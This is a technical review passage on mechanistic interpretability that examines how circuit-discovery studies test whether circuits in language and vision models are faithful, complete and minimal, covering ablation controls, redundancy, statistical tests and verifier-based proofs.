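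Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading counted as valid if each neuron's activations matched the output of its assigned gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when an experimenter changed those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So neither the location of the computation nor the algorithm was unique.

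When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. These trends suggest opposite predictions for language models, which are much larger but also have to do many more things with the same parts. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

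These counts are more reliable than the results for GPT-2 small because they don't depend on a search method, but they measure something different. Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit be accurate, so a working circuit with a harmless connection added can count as another circuit. The 85 circuits may therefore include many near-copies. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, and ask why an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than another.

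### Able to do the task, or used for it

Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backups by saying that the alternatives are "already present and active during standard model operation". Every edge carries some signal in a normal run, so the alternatives must be active in that sense. But the experiments do not test the stronger claim that each circuit does the task in the intact model. Each circuit did the task with about 97% of the network's edges set to zero, a much larger disturbance than the ablations that reveal backups.

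A circuit that can perform a task alone may not perform it in the intact model, as with {A, B₂} in Model 2. The three-edge circuit is a stronger example because it comes from a real language model and its only attention head normally works against the answer.

Selection can also create an ability that the model doesn't use. The search adjusts about 32,500 probabilities until the surviving edges give the right answers, and some combination might succeed by accident. In their review of related work, Chen, Jin and colleagues mention the same concern about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. A probe may succeed because it is powerful, even if the model doesn't use the information. Running the circuit search on a network with shuffled weights would show how much accuracy selection can produce by itself.

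Researchers could test whether the full model uses a circuit by comparing the circuit's signals when it runs alone and when it runs inside the model. If the heads in circuit B attend to the same words and produce similar outputs in both settings, then B's success alone is good evidence about its normal role. Another test would remove the edges found only in A and those found only in B, first separately and then together, leaving the shared edges in place each time. If A and B are working alternatives, the model should still perform the task after either set is removed, but not after both are.

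Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues recall a debate about locating a variable inside a network by changing its activations. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that such changes can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model normally works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanations still predict and control the model's behavior, and that this is enough for many purposes.

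That defense doesn't cover the three-edge circuit. The circuit predicts the full model's answer on most prompts, but someone who relied on it to stop the model from answering "Mary" would remove the output of head 10.7. According to Wang and colleagues' measurements, this would strengthen the model's tendency to answer "Mary".

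## What removing a whole circuit shows

Removing either of the two nearly separate IOI circuits made GPT-2 small fail the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in 75 circuits they extracted from five models for a copying task. Many of the circuits differed considerably, but removing any one of them left the model unable to copy.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Each prompt is a string of unrelated words. Five words come first, followed by a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again. The model has to predict the target. In the corrupted version, random words replace the second set of five, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

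Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether models copy rare and common words with different circuits. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they generated three datasets with different words and ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copied correctly on at least 92.9% of prompts.

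The circuits contained an average of 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest. In the four larger models, the circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy when everything outside them carried signals from the corrupted prompt. But when zeros replaced those signals, circuits in the three largest models got at most 0.5% of prompts right.

Repeated runs on the same word-frequency band found different edges. Of all the edges found across three such runs, 68–73% appeared in all three in Pythia-70m, but only 21–27% did in Pythia-1.4b. Changing the frequency band made little further difference. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%.

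For the removal test, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the full model with only the circuit's edges corrupted. Accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits. For the other six, the model got one of 225 test prompts right.

### Keeping whole components or single edges

Suppose an attention head sends its output to 200 later components, and a circuit includes three of those 200 edges. Edge-level scoring keeps the three and corrupts the other 197. Component-level scoring, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, keeps all 200 because the head contributes at least one edge to the circuit.

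They compared edge-level and component-level scoring on what they call the universal core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was 12.4% at the edge level and 97.4% at the component level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the other models the difference was 22 to 57 points. With component-level scoring alone, the core would have seemed to be practically the whole mechanism, since the full model scored 97.9%. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4b already averaged 88% at the edge level, so component-level scoring could add at most 12 points.

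Removing whole components also removes many edges that the search did not select, which makes the model more likely to fail. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits contain less than 3% of the edges but involve 44% of the attention heads, and a model that loses 44% of its heads will probably fail whichever heads they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed only the selected edges, so their 0% results are more informative than results from removing whole heads would be.

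### Why different circuits can all pass

The results resemble the earlier example in which a behavior needs component b and either a or c. One search might find the circuit {a, b}, and another might find {b, c}.

| Experiment | Example | Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two circuits | 33% | 37–39% |
| One circuit alone | works | 88% accuracy |
| Full model without one circuit | fails | 0–0.4% |
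| Shared part alone | fails | 12% |
| Full model without the shared part | fails | 0% |

Removing {a, b} disables the model even though c is intact. Similarly, two circuits from the same band in Pythia-1.4b share about 1,270 of their roughly 2,280 edges. Removing one circuit leaves about 1,000 edges of the other, but these apparently cannot work without the shared ones.

The universal core gives the clearest evidence that passing the removal test does not make a circuit complete. Removing the core reduces accuracy to 0%, so it passes perfectly. Yet it is clearly incomplete, because in Pythia-1.4b it can do the task alone on only 12% of prompts. The core makes up about 27% of an average circuit in that model, and removing it is enough to explain why the model fails when the whole circuit is removed. The test therefore gives little evidence about the other 73% of the circuit's edges, or about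 edges outside the circuit that could replace them. In the voting model, a circuit likewise passes whenever c > n − q, even if it omits some voters.

This may also explain why ACDC's circuits passed, even though Chen, Yang and colleagues expected circuits found by noising alone to fail this test if the model has OR gates. Pythia may still have OR gates if all the alternatives depend on edges that every circuit includes.

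The failures rule out a second pathway that shares nothing with the removed circuit and could work despite the corrupted signals, because such a pathway would have kept accuracy high.

### One mechanism or several

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable circuits that implement the same mechanism. They call the apparent differences between frequency bands "phantom specialization".

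Much of their evidence supports this. Circuits found on one dataset did about as well on another dataset from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. The universal core also contains most of the heads known to copy repeated text. In Pythia-1b, for example, it includes every head they classified as an induction head. The edges that varied between conditions came disproportionately from heads that have diffuse attention or attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

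A larger shared core consists of the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this core closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the complete circuits. In Pythia-1.4b it scored about 92%, slightly better than the complete circuits. This shows that the shared edges are enough for the task, but not that the model lacks alternatives. If five searches each return either a or c, one of the two will appear at least three times, so the resulting core will work but may omit the other.

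Two of their other arguments are weaker. In the first, they added "band-specific" edges to the universal core and found that the edges helped on other bands almost as much as on the band they came from (73 points compared with 76 in Pythia-1.4b). But they also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the gap between the core and the complete circuit, so they probably added every edge outside the core. The result would then show only that complete circuits work across bands.

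In the second, they replaced the model's internal state at the final position with its state on a prompt from another band. The model then gave the other prompt's answer as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band. But the replacement worked best in late layers, where the model has probably already retrieved the answer. The result therefore suggests that the model stores rare and common answers in the same form, but leaves open whether it retrieves them in the same way.

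A control experiment shows that the method can detect different mechanisms. Small transformers were trained to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to look up a memorized answer after another. In the six models tested, circuits for the two tasks overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same task, and the parts specific to one task did not help with the other.

Pythia may have several independent pathways for copying, or one pathway that the search describes in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with independent pathways but do not establish them, and that telling these possibilities apart would require ablating several circuits.

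### Good and poor circuits with the same result

If removal measured the quality of a circuit, better circuits should leave less behind. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found no such difference. They looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, such as one multiple-choice question, and scored it as

1 − min(|L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(M′)|, 1).

Here L is the preference for the right answer over the wrong ones, M is the full model, C is the circuit and M′ is the full model on a corrupted prompt. The score is 1 if the circuit's preference matches the model's, and 0 if the two differ by at least as much as corrupting the prompt changes the model's preference.

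The basic method ranks edges with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and normal prompts. A better method builds a circuit this way from the prompt and from each of nine paraphrases, then keeps the circuit with the highest score. On exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, these circuits scored about 0.6 on average with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. The basic method needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

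When Wu and Barez removed the circuits instead, the rest of the model scored low whichever method had found the circuits. They consider this evidence that the circuits are necessary. They explain that if a circuit and the rest of the model both score low, neither contains a combination of edges that works alone. So a low score for the rest of the model is no evidence that the circuit is good. On multiple-choice questions, the rest of the model scored about 0.1 to 0.2, as did randomly chosen circuits.

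One possible reason is that good and poor circuits share a few indispensable edges. Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits for one IOI prompt, each found from a different set of prompts, and 66 edges appeared in all seven. Removing only those 66 would show whether losing them is enough to disable the model.

The scoring formula may also contribute, because it penalizes a circuit as much for doing better than the model as for doing worse. On one marketing question, the full model slightly disfavored the right answer (−0.04) and a circuit favored it (+0.10). The circuit still scored 0, because corrupting the prompt changed the model's preference by only 0.12. Once a circuit is removed, the rest of the model could likewise score 0 while still favoring the right answer, which reporting L itself would show.

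The size of a circuit also affects what removing it shows. Wu and Barez tested circuits of up to 300,000 edges, or 78% of the model, and almost any model would fail after losing that much.

### Searching again after the removal

Removing the first circuit and repeating the search is a more direct way to look for an alternative. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task in which the verb determines whether a person or a thing should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". They compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of more than 400 nouns for things and events.

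On the researchers' faithfulness scale, 1 means the circuit's response matches the full model's response to the original verb, and 0 means it matches the full model's response to the other verb. In each of four models, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then removed that circuit and searched the remaining connections. In a separate experiment, they removed only the circuit's 20 highest-ranked connections before searching again.

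| Model | Connections in the first circuit | Its faithfulness | Best second circuit, first circuit removed | Best second circuit, only 20 connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

The second search found almost nothing in any of the models, so Punzo and colleagues conclude that the first circuit was not just one of many equivalent choices. They add that the result does not rule out every form of distributed redundancy, since a backup might appear only with a different objective or different prompts, or in a much larger set of connections.

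Their own results give some support to the point about prompts. They tested the circuits on sentences from another dataset, with names as the possible answers. The full models chose correctly on 84–94% of these prompts, but the original circuits on only 5–52%. Other parts of the models evidently matter for animacy in other contexts.

The last column of the table shows that removing 20 connections took away at most 1.5% of the circuit. The second search could still use nearly all of the circuit, but it failed anyway. This suggests it would have failed even if the model had alternatives to most of the circuit, as long as those alternatives all needed the 20 removed connections.

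The most likely bottleneck is near the input. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and the connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-scoring in all four models. If the removed connections carry most of the information about the verb, too little of it reaches later components to distinguish the two verbs, however many ways those components have of using it.

### Controls that make a failure informative

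The most basic control is to remove random sets of the same size. Punzo and colleagues did this and found that it caused much less damage than removing their circuits. In a stricter control, they removed other highly ranked connections instead of the top 20. They tried each consecutive group of 20 from rank 21 to rank 200, as well as 100 random samples from the same range. Removing the top 20 left a faithfulness of 0.01–0.06, while the most damaging alternative left 0.58–0.74, depending on the model. The failure was therefore specific to the top 20, since removing 20 other important connections did not cause it.

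An experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows how much such a control can change the conclusion. In Pythia-160m, removing the edges of heads that attend mainly to the start-of-text marker lowered the circuit's accuracy from 90% to 22%. Removing the same number of random edges lowered it to 0.9%, so the first drop doesn't show that those edges matter more than others.

The main random control for the 75 copying circuits tests sufficiency. Each circuit did better alone than 100 random sets of the same size, but this does not show how the full model would do with a random set removed. That missing comparison matters most for Pythia-70m, where removing a circuit takes out almost a third of all edges, and less for Pythia-1.4b, where the circuits are under 3% of the model.

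The replacement signals need checking as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their study on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Removing the circuits left an accuracy of at most 0.89%, although guessing would give 50%. The corrupted prompts switch the subject between singular and plural, which reverses the signal instead of removing it. The rest of the model could not outweigh the reversed signal, but it might have chosen the right verb without it. The animacy experiments have the same problem, because their replacement signals come from a prompt with the opposite kind of verb. A neutral replacement, such as an average over both kinds of prompt, would be a fairer test of what the rest of the model can do.

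It also helps to check that the damaged model can still perform another task. Before searching for circuits in their small two-task transformers, Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated all the attention heads after the first layer. In one model, copying fell from 100% to 0% while the memorized task stayed at 100%. Ablating the MLP layers in the same part of the model lowered performance on the memorized task to 20% and left copying at 99%. Each ablation left one task almost unaffected, so general damage cannot explain the failures.

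None of these controls can reveal alternatives that share a bottleneck with the circuit. To find those, researchers can remove the circuit in parts. If removing a few edges is enough to disable the model, they can then keep those edges and remove the rest of the circuit. In the example with b and either a or c, this means keeping b and removing a, which exposes the missing c. For the animacy circuits, it would mean keeping the top 20 connections, removing the thousands of others and then searching for a replacement.

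## Testing minimality in large circuits

When removing a circuit disables a model, a few essential edges may be responsible, so the result doesn't show whether the circuit needs its other edges. Minimality tests address that question, but the original version is hard to apply to large circuits. In a circuit of 26 heads, each head has about 34 million possible sets K. Later methods avoid searching through these sets, partly by changing what "minimal" means.

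### Three meanings of minimal

Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if, for each member, there is some set K such that removing the member changes the score once K has been removed. Other researchers call a circuit minimal only if removing any member or group of members makes it unfaithful. Under the strictest definition, a circuit is minimal if the model has no faithful circuit with fewer components.

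| Circuit | Each member matters in some context | No member or group can go | No smaller circuit exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters, quota of three | yes | no | no |
| Three of those voters | yes | yes | yes |
| {B, C}, where A alone would also work | yes | yes | no |
| A with a cancelling pair | yes | no | no |

The full set of five voters meets only the weakest definition, because any two of them can be removed. The third row shows how the two stricter definitions differ. If A can produce a behavior alone, and B and C can produce it only together, then neither B nor C can be removed from the circuit {B, C}, but {A} is a smaller circuit that produces the same behavior.

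A circuit that meets a stricter definition of minimality also meets the weaker ones. A smallest circuit can't contain a removable group, because removing the group would leave a smaller circuit. If no single member can be removed, each one matters when K is empty.

### Comparing edges with random additions

Wang and colleagues also left open how large a change must be to count. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, offered a statistical answer that requires no search over K. They measured the effect of an edge e in a circuit C as

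effect(e, C) = average of |s(C) − s(C∖{e})|,

where s is the score on one prompt. Taking the absolute value before averaging means that an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still has an effect.

"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" tests whether an edge is necessary by comparing the effect of removing it with the effects of removing edges assumed to be irrelevant. For each comparison, a random path from the model's input to its output was added to the circuit, one of the new edges was removed, and the change in score was recorded. This was done 10,000 times for each circuit in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for each of the others. A necessary edge should have a larger effect than at least 90% of these random edges. If the evidence showed that an edge fell short, it was called unnecessary, and a circuit with even one unnecessary edge failed the test. The threshold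 for evidence was corrected for the number of edges tested, since testing many edges would otherwise produce some failures by chance.

Their independence test removes the whole circuit. For each prompt, they recorded the model's score with and without the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent. This can be stricter than checking for poor performance, because a model without the circuit may score badly on every prompt but still do slightly better on those where the intact model scores higher, which would show that some relevant information remains.

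They applied both tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from short programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The induction task is to continue repeated text, such as by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Model | Minimality test | Independence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | built by Tracr | both pass | both pass |
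| Induction | 2-layer attention-only transformer | passes | passes |
| Docstring | 4-layer attention-only transformer | reports conflict | fails |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fails | fails |

Shi and colleagues report in the main text that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but in an appendix they report that only the induction and compiled circuits do. They also found that they could remove a few docstring edges without affecting faithfulness. An edge passes the test if it has a larger effect than most random additions. They explain that the random edges in this small model had effects close to zero, so an edge could pass with a very small effect.

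Passing the independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no relationship. The induction data was 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real relationship.

### How a redundant edge would fare

The minimality test removes one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so K is always empty. If the circuit contains all five voters, removing any one leaves the score unchanged, so the test labels all five unnecessary, even though deleting them all would destroy the behavior. If the circuit contains only three voters, removing any one breaks it, so all three pass. The test therefore penalizes a circuit for including spares, although the original criterion accepts them.

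It also misses groups that can go only together, such as a cancelling pair.

Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by removing edges cumulatively, starting with the one that had the smallest effect. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit without reducing faithfulness. In the voting example, the same procedure would remove two voters and then stop, which is much safer than deleting every edge labeled unnecessary. But it can't distinguish spares from idle edges, since both can be removed without reducing faithfulness. The IOI circuit includes eight backup name movers, so some of its removable edges may belong to heads that matter once the name movers are gone. Testing each edge again after removing the name movers would identify those edges.

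The result of the independence test depends on how much the components outside the circuit can do. If one voter is enough and the circuit leaves one out, the damaged model scores the same as the intact model on every prompt, and the test can detect the omission as long as scores vary between prompts. If the quota is three and the circuit contains three voters, the other two always fail. Their score is constant and therefore independent of the intact model's score, so the circuit passes even though it omits two voters. If the intact model had the same score on every prompt, any circuit would pass, including an empty one.

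### Proofs instead of samples

In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues published a method that replaces these samples with proofs. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a range. They join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network, and the verifier checks whether the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance for any input in the range.

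A circuit can be proved faithful in two senses. For input robustness, the circuit must match the model on every image close to the given ones when the omitted components are set to zero. For patching robustness, the image stays fixed, and the circuit must match the model for every set of values that the omitted components could take on nearby images. Ordinary tests try only one set of replacement values or a sample of them.

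The proofs establish that a circuit is faithful, but the sense in which it is minimal depends on the search procedure. The procedure that needs the fewest tests is a binary search, which deletes the first half of a list of components, then deletes more if the circuit still works and fewer if it doesn't. Suppose the list is voter 1, voter 2, voter 3, two idle components, voter 4 and voter 5, with a quota of three. The search finds that it can delete the first two voters but not the first three, so it stops after three tests and keeps both idle components. Going through the list one component at a time takes seven tests but removes both idle components.

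If adding components never breaks faithfulness, the one-at-a-time search ends with a subset-minimal circuit, but not always with a smallest one. For example, suppose a circuit is faithful if it contains either A or both B and C. If the search deletes A first, it ends with {B, C}, but if it goes through the components in the reverse order, it ends with {A}.

### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

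To find a smallest circuit without testing every possible one, Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, each of which shares at least one component with every faithful circuit. The smallest set that has a component in common with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.

To see why, suppose that a set H contains at least one component from every blocking set but is not faithful. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every subset of H is unfaithful too, so the components outside H form a blocking set. But H contains none of those components, which contradicts the assumption, so H must be faithful. If H is also a smallest set that contains a component from every blocking set, no smaller circuit can be faithful, because every faithful circuit must contain one too.

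With five voters and a quota of three, the search proceeds as follows:

1. It removes each voter alone. All five tests leave four voters, so the model works.
2. It removes each of the ten pairs. Three voters remain, so the model still works.
3. It removes each of the ten trios. Two voters remain, so the model fails every time, and all ten trios are blocking sets.
4. It looks for the smallest set that touches all ten. Voters 1 and 2 miss the trio {3, 4, 5}, and every other pair misses a trio in the same way. Three voters always touch every trio, so a smallest circuit has three.

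The search needs 25 removal tests and returns one of the ten possible circuits. That circuit alone doesn't show that the other two voters could have replaced any of its members.

The blocking sets do show which components matter, although Hadad and colleagues use them only to find small circuits. The search skips any set that contains a blocking set it has already found, so every blocking set on its list needs all its members to block. For example, if {1, 2, 3} is on the list, the model still works without voters 1 and 2 but breaks when voter 3 is also removed. The pair {1, 2} is therefore the set K that shows that voter 3 matters. The same holds for every member of every blocking set on the list, whereas an idle component appears in none of them. A full list would therefore identify every component that belongs in a complete circuit. The size of the smallest listed set containing a component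 would also give that component's degree of responsibility.

Redundancy makes the list slow to compute. In the voting model, the smallest blocking sets have n − q + 1 members, so every spare voter makes them larger. With eleven voters and a quota of two, they have ten members. A search limited to sets of up to three voters would run 231 tests without finding a blocking set, so it would give no useful lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

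### When adding a component breaks the circuit

The search tests whether a set is blocking by removing it from the full model. This test is correct only if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A pair of constants that cancel each other violates this assumption, because A is faithful alone but not when only one of the constants is added.

For A and its cancelling pair, removing any one of the three components breaks the full model. The search therefore lists {A}, {+1} and {−1} as blocking sets and wrongly concludes that the smallest circuit must contain all three. The circuit {A} is faithful on its own, so neither constant is a blocking set. Real networks may behave this way too. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness did not change steadily in one direction, which they attributed to complex mechanisms such as the negative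 name movers.

Hadad and colleagues prove that two conditions together guarantee the assumption for their combined test of input and patching robustness. First, the images that supply replacement values must include every image on which the circuit has to work. Second, when the activations of some components come from one image and those of others from a second image, there must be a single image that produces the whole combination.

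That second condition is very hard to meet. In a network with several layers, the activations of one layer determine those of the next. If researchers combine the first layer's activations on one image with the second layer's on another, usually no image will produce both. The theorem describes when the method is safe, but its conditions are unlikely to hold for most deep networks, including the one in the blocking-set experiment.

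### Circuit sizes and run times

The experiments used four small vision networks, and each circuit had to match the model on up to three images. The table shows results for the search that deletes one component at a time. The ordinary version of this search checked faithfulness only on the given images. The researchers then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits were also faithful on all nearby images.

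| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that work on all nearby images | Proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Read digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Classify traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
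| Guide a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(One appendix gives the digit network 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

Ordinary searches took less than a second. The circuits proved to work on every nearby image had about one to three more components on average than the ordinary ones, more than half of which failed on at least one nearby image. This is good evidence that a circuit can look smaller than it should because researchers tested it on too few inputs. The size of a proved circuit also depends on how much the guarantee allows the image to vary. In the digit network, proved circuits had 14.5 neurons when each pixel could vary by 0.005, and 28.8 when it could vary by 0.05.

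Patching robustness took longer to prove, averaging from 3 minutes for the aircraft network to 90 minutes for the photo network. Its results are also harder to compare with those of ordinary ablation because the replacement values come from slightly altered copies of the same image. An omitted neuron therefore still carries most of its normal information, so a circuit can leave out neurons that the task needs. In the digit network, the average circuit grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons as the permitted change in each pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.05. One run of the blocking-set experiment returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded.

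They tried the blocking-set method only on the digit network, with one image from each of 50 sets. They limited the search to blocking sets of at most three neurons, which still required thousands of verifier calls per image, spread over 14 parallel workers. Raising the limit to four would add as many as 46,376 sets. On some images, the set that included a neuron from every blocking set was itself faithful, and on some, the one-at-a-time search had already reached the same size. On the rest, the method gave only a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

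Both results depend on the assumption that adding components never makes a circuit less faithful. Hadad and colleagues report that no circuit was smaller than its bound, which is consistent with the assumption. But a cancelling pair would also pass this check, because the one-at-a-time search and the blocking-set search would both return all three components.

None of these networks has more than 72 components, while GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers still have major difficulties with transformers. For language models, researchers therefore rely on ablations at selected values.

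### A circuit that keeps 67 heads

Gao and Gao's November 2026 study of in-context learning shows what happens to minimality when many heads each contribute a little. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt contains up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for descriptions of a pleasant evening and "bar" for complaints, followed by a new sentence for the model to label.

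In this account, some heads store the class of each example sentence at its label. For a new sentence, "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches and copy them, and later heads turn the result into logits. Another group, the "brakes", works against the most recent label.

The faithfulness test of the 67 heads, described in the first section, replaced outputs only at the final position and let all earlier positions run normally. It therefore shows whether those heads can read the stored labels, but not whether they can store them.

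The 67 heads had done no better than a random set when the replacement values were averages from ordinary text. Gao and Gao found that these averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages from the task prompts were. Replacing about a thousand outputs with such values probably put the late layers in a state that never normally occurs.

Even replacements taken from task prompts could give misleading results. One early version used a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels. On prompts with symbol-like labels such as "foo", a larger set of 79 heads then appeared to beat the full model by 0.49. The same heads scored 0.28 below the full model when the replacement came from a different prompt with the same pair of labels. The earlier replacement had preserved information about which sentences belonged together, so the removed heads could still help.

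Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when labels are meaningful words, for a total of 189. The table shows the margin for the right label under the corrected resampling.

| Heads kept at the final position | Symbol-like labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

They call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers that perform the task, because removing the remaining heads there does not lower the margin. But by the original measure, |F(M) − F(C)|, it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit. Its margin differs from the full model's by 0.89 and 1.26, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the smaller circuit. On balance, the omitted heads lower the margin, and a complete circuit would have to include them.

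### Why the account is not a sparse circuit

Gao and Gao say that their account differs from a sparse circuit on minimality because no single reader or brake is necessary. Removing one reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09, while removing the selected group of 20 lowers it by 0.74. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers changes the margin by 0.02.

They explain this with a limit on output. If each head can add at most β to the margin directly, and direct contributions from heads produce a total margin of M, at least

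⌈M/β⌉

heads must contribute. In Qwen3-4B, no head adds more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. This rules out a circuit in which one head supplies the whole answer. It doesn't show that any of the heads is replaceable, because seven heads that each add 0.2 would all be needed for the full margin.

The removal results leave the same question open. Removing 20 readers causes a loss of 0.74, an average of 0.037 each, which is compatible with contributions that add up. In that case, whether the circuit is minimal depends on how close to the model it must come to count as faithful. With a tolerance of 0.1, a researcher can drop any one reader but not all 20. A stricter tolerance might make every reader necessary.

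Gao and Gao acknowledge that they did not run the test that Wang and colleagues proposed, which allows other heads to be removed before testing whether a given head is necessary. Their results therefore don't show that the circuit fails the original criterion. Removing half of the readers before testing each of the others would help to distinguish whether the readers' contributions add up or the readers replace one another. Each remaining reader should have the same effect as before if the contributions add up, and a larger effect if the readers replace one another.

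They tested whether a few readers could replace many if their outputs were larger. Doubling the outputs of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 on rare-word labels. Removing the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89, and quadrupling the outputs of the three recovered only about half of that loss. Multiplying their outputs by eight made the result worse. Limited output is therefore not the only reason the model uses so many readers. The other seventeen apparently carry information that the three lack, so the readers, unlike the voters in Model 1, are not interchangeable.
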